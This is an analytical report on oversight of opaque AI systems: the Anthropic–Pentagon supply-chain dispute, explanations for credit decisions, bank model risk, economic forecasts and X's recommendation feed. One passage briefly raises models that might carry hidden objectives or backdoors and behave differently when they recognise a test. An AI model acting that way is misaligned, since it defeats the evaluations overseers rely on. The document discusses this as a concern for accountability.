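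This is good evidence that a government can disclose the rules of a secret programme, and some of its failures to follow them, while protecting individual operations. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a judge can explain in a few pages how an agency interpreted a statute, but nobody may be able to explain in the same way why a model flagged someone. The court also depends on what agencies tell it, and agencies have given it inaccurate information before. A published opinion could still reveal what an AI system was for, whose data it used, how often it made mistakes and who had tested it.

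### Rules that the executive wrote for itself

Deeks observes that the only substantive rules on the executive's national security AI so far have come from the executive itself. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 required agencies to compile annual inventories of systems with a high impact on rights and safety, but did not require them to publish the inventories. It also required oversight staff to report to the heads of their agencies each year and to release an unclassified version of the report as far as practicable. In July 2025, Patel recommended that agencies publish summaries of the inventories too. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security already made similar disclosures about some of their other AI systems.

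The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Patel points out that the directive neither defines "appropriate" nor specifies who would be held responsible if a weapon's use violated the laws of war. Even if a commander followed the directive, an inspector could have no definite standard for verifying it.

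Rules of this kind are also weak because the executive can change its priorities at any time. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department (now calling itself the Department of War), issued an AI strategy in which he promised to replace "utopian idealism" about responsible AI with realism. He ordered officials to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, and one supplier refused to accept it.

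### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, Anthropic offered to drop most of its restrictions but keep those two prohibitions.

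The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out Anthropic's reasons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The company also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

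On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. The next day, the official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying they were "very close".

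The two designations were made under different laws, so they were challenged in separate court cases. In August, the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. In September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
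|---|---|---|
| Risk that the law covers | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product, even with good intentions |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Outcome | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The appeals court said it did not dispute the California ruling on the narrower law, so both decisions about supply-chain risk can stand. But they conflict over whether the government retaliated against free speech.

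In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that "manipulate" should cover only subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

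### Opacity as an argument for the government

Deeks presents opacity as an obstacle for those who oversee the executive, but in this dispute the executive cited it as an argument against a supplier. The Pentagon wrote in its memorandum on Anthropic that it would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May.

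This worry has some basis, because tests cannot rule out a hidden objective in a model that can tell it is being tested. But the same is true of any frontier model the Pentagon might buy instead. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models and relied instead on its distrust of Anthropic. The evidence in that case also showed that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. The D.C. Circuit answered that the Pentagon would need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains one.

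Although the dependence described in that answer is real, it does not justify having no limits. A department that cannot inspect what it buys has good reason to want several suppliers, outside tests and the right to keep using an old version, but removing a ban on mass surveillance would not make the model easier to understand.

### Who should set the limits

Patel predicted in 2025 that technology companies were unlikely to restrain national security agencies. Anthropic tried to, but the attempt showed that a supplier can do little alone. Its limits existed only in a contract, and it could not see what officials asked Claude or block a forbidden request. Hegseth told the company that other vendors had never raised the same concerns, so he could buy from them instead.

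Letting a supplier set limits also raises a democratic objection. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the government's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for operations. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Voters did not choose Amodei, who himself wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

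However, Anthropic's two limits rest on different kinds of claim. One is technical. Anthropic has unusual knowledge of whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, and a customer would be unwise to ignore its warning. The other limit depends on how much surveillance Americans should accept. That is a choice about values, and Dahl's objection to guardians applies to a company making it as much as to a general.

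The executive has a better claim to make such choices, since voters elect the president and commanders know what an operation requires. But a clause allowing "any lawful use" restricts the executive only as much as the law does. If Anthropic is right that surveillance law did not anticipate AI, the clause permits uses that legislators did not foresee and so did not prohibit. The executive's own lawyers will also often decide in secret what counts as lawful.

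Courts can enforce a limit, but they need a law to apply and someone to bring a case. The two courts ruled on procurement, procedure and free speech, because the challenger was a company that had lost business. Neither decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation, saying it was reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI during a war.

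The legislature is therefore the right body to set limits on use. A statute would bind the executive and every supplier, so a contract that allows any lawful use would automatically include the limit. But Congress may be slow to act. Handrinos (2026), in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, reports that Deeks sees only small steps so far and expects more of the same unless there is a major crisis. Until Congress acts, a supplier's open refusal is a useful stopgap because it at least shows the public what the government wants to do, but fewer companies will refuse if the government can designate them a security risk for doing so.

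Someone would also have to check that agencies obeyed the statute. The government version of Claude already records a risk score for each prompt, though Anthropic cannot see the scores. An inspector general or an expert board with the right clearance could examine them and draw a random sample of the prompts. If a sample of 3,000 contained no breach, the inspector could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. At a million prompts a month, there could still be up to 1,000 breaches a month, so the inspector would also need to search the riskiest prompts directly. Congress would first have to define "mass surveillance" precisely enough for an inspector to recognise it.

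## Economic prediction: credit scores, bank models and official forecasts

Someone refused a loan knows about it at once, unlike most people under secret surveillance. In the United States, that person has had a legal right to the lender's reasons since the 1970s, so lending offers decades of experience with a duty to explain. When Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, legislators wanted applicants to learn, for example, that they had only recently changed jobs or already owed too much, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

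### What lenders have to explain

A US lender has 30 days to respond to a complete application. If it refuses, it must give its principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and it can't simply reply that the applicant's score was too low. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, requires the reasons to be factors that the lender actually scored, even if the applicant can't see what a factor such as "age of automobile" has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

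In 2022 the CFPB warned lenders not to use complex algorithms that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It withdrew this warning in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not change the statutes, the regulations or the official interpretations, as the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, explained in a legal update (NCLC (2025)). In late 2026 a lender must still give applicants its real reasons, however complicated its model is.

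The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that a computer makes alone. The EU's Court of Justice has decided two cases about how this applies to credit scores. In the first, SCHUFA (C-634/21), a German credit agency had told a woman her score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. The agency argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court ruled in December 2023 that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the agency could have refused to explain the score on the grounds that it made no decision, and the bank could not have explained it either because it had never seen the calculation.

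The second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. A suitable explanation might instead show how much different data would have changed the result.

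According to datenschutz notizen, Dun & Bradstreet wanted to keep its calculation logic and exact data sources secret, which Austrian law generally allowed. The court rejected this general exemption. A company that claims a trade secret must now show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. This is close to Pasquale's qualified transparency, applied case by case.

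Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a person makes using the output of a high-risk system. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. The person affected can ask whoever uses the system to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, unless other EU law already gives them that right. The article has no procedure of its own for trade secrets.

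The start date of this right is less clear. It was originally 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, with those for credit scoring applying by December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would delay the section that defines which systems are high-risk but not Article 86, so the right could take effect before the definition it depends on. In late 2026, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

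### Two true explanations

The invented lender's original scorecard shows how much freedom these laws leave. The refused applicant scored 38 and needed 45, after five years in the same job, with an income of $40,000, one missed payment and 12% of income going to debts. A counterfactual explanation states which change would have altered the decision, and the lender could truthfully send either of these:

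- "We would have approved your loan if you had not missed a payment." The score would have been 48.
- "We would have approved your loan if your debts had taken 5% of your income." The score would have been exactly 45.

An applicant given the first explanation would check the payment record and dispute it if it was wrong, or wait a year until the missed payment no longer counted. An applicant given only the second would pay off debts, and might spend months doing so when the real problem was a clerk's mistake.

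*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change that would alter the output. But there is no natural way to decide whether one missed payment is a smaller change than seven percentage points of debt, so somebody has to choose a scale, and in practice the lender does.

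Following a true explanation can even lower the applicant's score. With an income of $50,000 and the same debts, which would then take 9.6% of income, the applicant would have scored 45.4. But if they changed jobs to earn the extra $10,000, they would lose the 10 points for their five years with the old employer and score 35.4, lower than before.

US lenders have a similar choice when they select their reasons. Among other methods, the CFPB's commentary lets a lender compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed or for all applicants. Suppose the averages are as follows.

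| Factor | Applicant | People who just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in the job | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Income | 20 | 20 | 28 |
| Missed payments | −10 | −5 | −6 |
| Debts | −12 | −10 | −8 |
| Total, with the 30 starting points | 38 | 45 | 56 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant lost the most points on missed payments (5), followed by debts (2), and income would not appear in the letter. Compared with all applicants, the applicant lost 8 points on income, which makes it the main reason.

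The choice of comparison also matters for SHAP, a popular method of explaining complex models. SHAP takes the difference between one prediction and an average prediction and assigns each input a share of it. For a simple sum like this scorecard, it gives the same gaps as the table, so the main reason it gives would be income or missed payments, depending on the comparison group. For complex models, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that such explanations may not match what the model did and can change drastically after a small change in the data. There is also no accepted test of whether an explanation is correct.

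### What the refusal letter leaves out

The applicant can't learn from either counterfactual whether 10 points is a reasonable penalty for a missed payment, or whether the formula is fair to different groups. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 600 men but only 480 women score high enough to be approved, mainly because women who took time off to raise children have spent fewer years in their current jobs. Even if the lender sent each of the 520 refused women an accurate letter, none of them could detect the pattern from her own. Someone would have to compare the approval rates, then find out whether years in a job predict repayment and whether another factor would predict it equally well with less harm to women.

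US law used to encourage that comparison more than it does now. Disparate-impact liability makes a lender answerable for a policy with discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In April 2026 the CFPB (2026) published a rule, which was due to take effect in July, that changed how the Equal Credit Opportunity Act treats such effects. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026), the agency will no longer use statistical analyses of this kind under the Act.

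On 29 October, the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn the rule. Writing for the National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to represent them, Rouzer (2026) sets out their case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Under the new rule, deliberate discrimination remains illegal and lenders still have to send all 520 letters, but the agency gives up the statistical comparison that could reveal the pattern.

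Some lenders may also be unable to write an accurate letter. Jankov and Piernot pointed out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) that the organisation with a legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A lender may buy its software from one company, which runs a model from a second company on the servers of a third. The lender's records may show the system's inputs and outputs, but not which version of the model it used, which documents the model retrieved or what threshold applied that day. If a supplier has since updated the model, the lender may not be able to reproduce the decision.

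The SCHUFA ruling partly closed this gap by placing a duty on the credit agency that calculates the score. The gap is harder to close when five companies each control part of the process. A law could require lenders to save the inputs, model version and settings for every refusal, and require suppliers to keep old versions available for as long as applicants can bring a claim. A court could then establish what had happened, although neither measure would make the model understandable.

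### How supervisors check banks' models

Banks also use models to set prices, detect fraud and estimate their own losses. Customers never see most of these models, so bank supervisors expect banks to check them. The current US framework is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three agencies issued jointly in April to replace guidance from 2011. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

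Its central idea is "effective challenge", meaning that objective experts examine a model critically and can get it changed. They need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the bank for others to act on their findings. They examine the model's design and data, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. When a design is too complex to evaluate from theory, they can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others.

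Comparing predictions with outcomes works well for ordinary lending because banks have so many loans. Suppose a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 260 do. If defaults were independent, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 28, so the bank should suspect the model. But defaults are not independent, because many borrowers stop paying at once when, for example, a large local employer closes. Experts then have to decide whether the model was wrong or the extra defaults were bad luck.

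The US guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing, and leaves each bank to work out its own controls for them. The guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

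Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found a similar difficulty in the rules of several countries. Supervisors usually demand closer scrutiny of riskier models, and a model that nobody can explain counts as riskier, so the demand for an explanation is greatest for the models that are hardest to explain. The problem is worse when a model comes from an outside supplier. In a UK survey the paper cites, half of the firms only partly understood the AI they used. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates does not allow a bank to treat a supplier's model as fit for use unless the bank fully understands the model.

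The BIS paper suggests a more flexible rule. A bank would have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, which would also test Rudin's claim about accuracy. Supervisors could then allow a model that falls somewhat short of the standard for explanations if it performs clearly and significantly better. In return, the bank would test the model often, monitor its output, set it to halt automatically in extreme conditions, and be ready to withdraw it quickly.

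This is a sensible compromise for a model that detects card fraud, because the bank soon learns which alerts were right. It is riskier for models that determine a bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors do. A bank that underestimates its risks can hold less capital and may look more profitable for years, until a crisis exposes the mistake. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues therefore suggest restricting complex models to certain types of risk or applying a stricter "output floor".

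An output floor limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. Under the international standard, Basel III, the risk total a bank uses must be at least 72.5% of the total from a standard formula. If the standard formula gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8%, it needs $5.8 billion of capital instead of $4.8 billion. Supervisors can enforce this limit without understanding the model, much as a bank can block an AI agent's payments above $500.

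### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, an economic forecast can affect what it predicts. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is failing and withdraw their money. If the depositors had believed a model's forecast instead, it would have proved accurate whether it predicted failure or survival, so the model's record could not show which forecast it should have made.

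Credit scores can have the same effect on a smaller scale. On a five-year loan of $10,000, a borrower pays about $203 a month at 8% interest and $288 a month at 24%. If a lender charges the higher rate because its model predicts trouble repaying, the extra $85 a month makes that trouble more likely. A default then counts as a correct prediction, and the lender uses it to train the next version of the model.

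Forecasters can sometimes allow for people's reactions to a forecast, as the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954. Suppose firms base their prices partly on the central bank's inflation forecast, f, so that inflation turns out to be 1 + 0.5f percent. If the bank forecasts 4%, inflation will be 3% and the forecast will be wrong, but a forecast of 2% will be correct. To find the correct forecast, the bank has to know how firms will respond, which it may not be able to learn from past data.

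A forecast can also be useful by prompting action that makes it wrong. If a central bank forecasts inflation of 4%, raises interest rates in response and brings inflation down to 2%, the forecast was wrong because the policy worked. To judge the forecast fairly, outsiders need to know what the bank assumed about interest rates.

### Why a good record can stop being a guide

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* that a model can fit the past well and still wrongly predict the effects of a new policy. People act on what they expect the government to do, so their behaviour changes when policy changes. Suppose unemployment has been half a point lower for every extra point of inflation, because prices rose faster than workers expected and hiring became cheaper. A government that raises inflation from 2% to 6% might expect unemployment to fall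 by two points. Once workers expect 6% inflation, they ask for higher wages, and the gain disappears.

Policy can change the meaning of a lender's data in the same way. During the pandemic, the US government paused payments on most federal student loans and reported many overdue ones as up to date. These borrowers then had clean records whether or not they could afford the payments. A model trained on earlier records would still have treated a clean record as a sign that the borrower could afford them.

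More data from before the change would not solve this problem. A drug trial, which London uses as his model for proven performance, can be a good guide for decades because human bodies change slowly, but a new law can change how people borrow within months.

### When many firms rely on similar models

Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of the applicants who would have repaid. If their mistakes are unrelated, such an applicant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being refused by all three. If the lenders buy the same model, the chance is 1 in 10, because an applicant refused by one would also be refused by the others. A supervisor who checked each lender separately would miss this difference, because each lender's error rate is the same in both cases.

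Losses can also spread between investors who use similar models. In August 2007, several hedge funds that traded shares using statistical models lost large sums within days. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested that at least one fund had sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash, and that this moved prices against other funds with similar holdings, which then sold as well. A fund could have tested its own model thoroughly without learning how many competitors would sell the same shares at the same time.

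In their new guidance, US regulators ask banks to consider what would happen if several of their models relied on the same assumptions or data. Each bank can do this only for its own models, so only a supervisor can compare models across banks. The European Banking Authority already has banks run their models on identical sets of loans and investments, mainly to find estimates that look too low. Supervisors could use the same results to find models whose estimates are too similar, and could ask which suppliers and training data the banks share. They could do this without understanding how any of the models work internally.

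### Central banks and their mistakes

Central banks use machine learning mostly to supplement conventional forecasts. In *An Interpretable Machine Learning Workflow with an Application to Economic Forecasting* (2023), Marcus Buckmann and Andreas Joseph of the Bank of England tested several methods of forecasting US unemployment a year ahead. Neural networks and other flexible models beat conventional linear ones. Buckmann and Joseph then used the idea behind SHAP to identify the relationships the models had learned, so that economists could judge whether those relationships made sense.

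At the European Central Bank, Michele Lenza, Inès Moutachaker and Joan Paredes combined many decision trees to forecast a range of possible inflation rates (*Density Forecasts of Inflation*, 2023). The method performed about as well as the best linear models and surveys of experts, and its central forecasts were close to the bank's own. One interpretation is that the bank's economists were already adjusting their mostly linear models by judgement, in ways they had never written down as a formula, which would make part of the old process opaque too.

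Central banks also disclose how inaccurate their forecasts have been. The Federal Reserve publishes the average size of past forecasting errors alongside its officials' projections, so readers can judge how far to trust the projections. In November 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at about 5% the following spring. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices. The Bank commissioned a review from Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve. He reported in 2024 that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, though other central banks had done similarly badly. He also criticised the Bank's outdated software and models. The Bank promised to act on all 12 of his recommendations.

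People who cannot follow a model's equations can still compare a forecast of 5% with an outcome of 11.1%. The public can rarely check credit models this way, because lenders do not publish their predictions. Even a central bank that publishes four forecasts a year has only 80 to check after 20 years, and few of those come just before a crisis.

### Which view the evidence favours

Lending and forecasting most strongly support the view that institutions can exercise control on the public's behalf. The women refused credit under the scorecard could not learn about the difference in approval rates from their letters, and a bank cannot tell whether its rivals depend on the same model. An institution with access to many decisions or many firms can detect both, often without understanding how the models work.

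Individual explanations are still worth keeping. The applicant is often the only person who knows that a missed payment was recorded in error, and no supervisor will check every file. Lenders have had to explain their decisions for half a century, so it is hard to argue that the duty is impractical. But a lender that can choose among several true explanations should have to disclose all the main ones.

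A model's track record is good evidence when outcomes arrive quickly and in large numbers, as in fraud detection. It is weakest before a recession or a major policy change, when a mistaken forecast does the most damage. Limits such as the output floor are more useful then because they do not depend on the model being right.

The case for institutions holds only if they use their powers. In 2026, US agencies said explicitly that banks could ignore the guidance on models without criticism, and the CFPB gave up a statistical tool for finding discrimination. Both were policy decisions that had nothing to do with how hard the models are to understand.

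## Entertainment: who controls what recommendation systems show

Unlike lenders, which have to write to applicants they refuse, platforms don't tell viewers which videos they left out. A single omission hardly matters enough to require a notice. Someone who watches 100 short videos a day won't notice if three of them are about football instead of two. But if the same change reaches 10 million viewers, football gains 10 million views a day and other subjects lose the same number. Musicians, comedians and newspapers then have a reason to change what they make.

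### How a feed chooses

A recommendation system works in four steps. X (2026) describes its own version in the documentation for the code behind its "For You" feed.

1. It gathers candidates. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. A model finds others by searching the whole platform for posts that match the user's past activity. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and blocked authors.
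2. It predicts reactions. A neural network adapted from Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, estimates how likely the user is to react to each post in 15 ways, such as liking it, replying, lingering on it or blocking its author.
3. It turns the predictions into a score by multiplying each probability by a weight and adding up the results. Likes and shares have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones.
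4. It ranks the posts by score and shows the highest. To keep one author from filling the feed, X first lowers the scores of repeated authors.

(These weights are not the ones inside a neural network. There are only a handful of them, and each has a plain meaning.)

Nobody can follow the second step in detail, because a large trained model makes the predictions. The third step is as simple as the invented lender's scorecard. Suppose a video platform predicts only whether a user will finish a video and whether they will like it. The company has fixed the weight of a like at 20 and is deciding whether to give finishing a weight of 10 or 2.

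| Video | Chance of finishing | Chance of a like | Score if finishing has weight 10 | Score if finishing has weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street fight | 70% | 5% | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Comedy sketch | 50% | 10% | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Guitar lesson | 30% | 14% | 5.8 | 3.4 |

Changing one ranking weight reverses the order, although the model and its predictions stay the same. A citizen who can't understand the neural network can still have an opinion about how much finishing a video should count. But the weights alone don't show that street fights do well. To learn that, someone has to look at the predictions or count what appears in the feed.

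### What X published

Twitter, as X was then called, released much of its ranking code in March 2023, and soon afterwards published the weights for ten reactions. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply had 13.5, and a reply that the post's author engaged with had 75. A report had a weight of −369. Replies are rarer than likes, so the difference in practice was smaller than these figures suggest, but anyone could see that the company valued conversation far above approval. Readers of the code also found labels that marked whether an author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. The company said it used the labels only to collect statistics, and it deleted them. Outsiders could not check that claim against the live system, because the release did not include the trained models or the data.

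In January 2026 Musk promised to publish the code for X's new algorithm within a week and to update it every month with notes on the changes. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the company released the code on 20 January. The documentation lists one update since then, dated 15 May. It added a small trained model, so outsiders can now run the whole process, though not with the model that ranks the real feed.

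X says it has removed every hand-made feature and most rules of thumb, and that the neural network now determines what is relevant from each user's history. The weights are therefore the main part of the system that people can still read, but the documentation gives the formula without the weights' values. A reader can learn that likes help a post and blocks hurt it, but can't use the documentation to rank the three videos above, so the 2023 release was more useful to citizens.

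### What outsiders measured

Researchers have learned more about the feed's effects by studying what it shows than by reading its code. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

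The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings typically vary) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). They also left users feeling worse about that side (0.17). Yet users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked. When the researchers reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted to see, users saw less anger and hostility, but possibly more content that agreed with their existing views. The study measured reactions to individual tweets, not lasting changes of opinion.

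*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a language model reordered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers as they browsed over ten days. It moved posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party either up or down. The researchers did not need X's permission to do this. Seeing more of these posts immediately increased sadness and anger. In the version published in Science in 2025, the reordering also shifted people's feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. That shift is small, but the experiment was short and moved only one kind of post.

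In a longer experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to X's own algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not shift in the opposite direction.

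The likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and they kept following them. Even the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. This may also explain why an earlier study that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes.

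The results for switching the algorithm on come from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed, and they may react differently from users who never changed the default. The experiment also found no effect on hostility between the parties, whereas Piccardi and colleagues found one. Both results can be right because X's algorithm changes everything in the feed at once, while their experiment moved only the posts most likely to cause hostility.

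None of the ten weights published in 2023 is about politics, so nobody could have predicted the shift towards conservative views by reading them. Entertainment accounts supplied 52% of the posts in X's algorithmic feed and 42% in the chronological one, but the researchers surveyed people's politics, not their taste in music or comedy, so we can learn little from the experiments about culture more broadly.

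### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Several of its duties concern recommendation systems:

- Platforms must state the main parameters of their recommendation systems in plain language, including which criteria matter most and why.
- The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each system that does not rely on profiling the user.
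- They must assess each year how their design, including their recommendation systems, could cause serious harm to society, and then reduce those risks.
- They must pay for an independent audit every year.
- They must give researchers access to public data and, under European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025), give qualified researchers access to internal data.

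The European Commission enforces these rules for the largest platforms and can order them to explain how their algorithms work. In 2023 it opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in Seville to provide the technical expertise it needs for this work. The centre's scientists test recommendation systems and help the Commission examine platforms' evidence. The scientists cannot fine a company or order it to change its feed. Those decisions stay with officials who answer to elected governments and the European Parliament.

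As written, these duties are close to what Pasquale proposed, but each has a gap. A platform can name its main parameters without publishing the weights. An option without profiling helps people who never wanted a personalised feed, but the experiment on X suggests that switching to a chronological feed will not undo what the algorithm has already changed. Most people also keep the default, as 76% of participants in that experiment had.

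Risk assessments depend on what the platform chooses to measure. TikTok uses software that is supposed to break up runs of similar videos when repetition could be harmful. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the company's 2025 risk report doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok allows. To show that its safeguards work, TikTok cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules. But the software deals with videos that break no rule, so that number doesn't show whether a teenager still sees five weight-loss videos in a row.

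Researchers who obtain access may also receive incomplete data about what users see. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes a test using accounts set up on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. The researchers recorded every post the accounts received, then requested the same posts through the platforms' official research tools. Instagram's tool left out 49% of the Instagram posts because the accounts that published them had too few followers. TikTok's tool gave researchers 32 of the 186 pieces of information that the company sends to a user's browser. Much of the missing information concerned the platforms' own decisions, such as whether they had pushed a post down the feed.

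According to Bekavac and Palmieri, the yearly audits have mostly checked procedures, and X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report of the first round. They compared what researchers receive with what users see, and suggest that auditors do the same.

### Enforcement against X and TikTok

In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches, none of which concerned ranking: misleading paid checkmarks, an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. X is asking an EU court to annul the decision, with the support of the US Justice Department.

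In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to improve its advertising archive and researchers' access, although the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to carry out the plan, after which an outside auditor will check the results.

The Commission has been investigating X's recommendation system since December 2023. In January 2026 it extended that investigation to cover X's switch to a Grok-based system, as Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026) reports. X made the switch before the Commission had reached a decision on the old system. The Commission also opened a case about the Grok chatbot, which X's users had used to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok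 is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. The chatbot case was still undecided in early December 2026.

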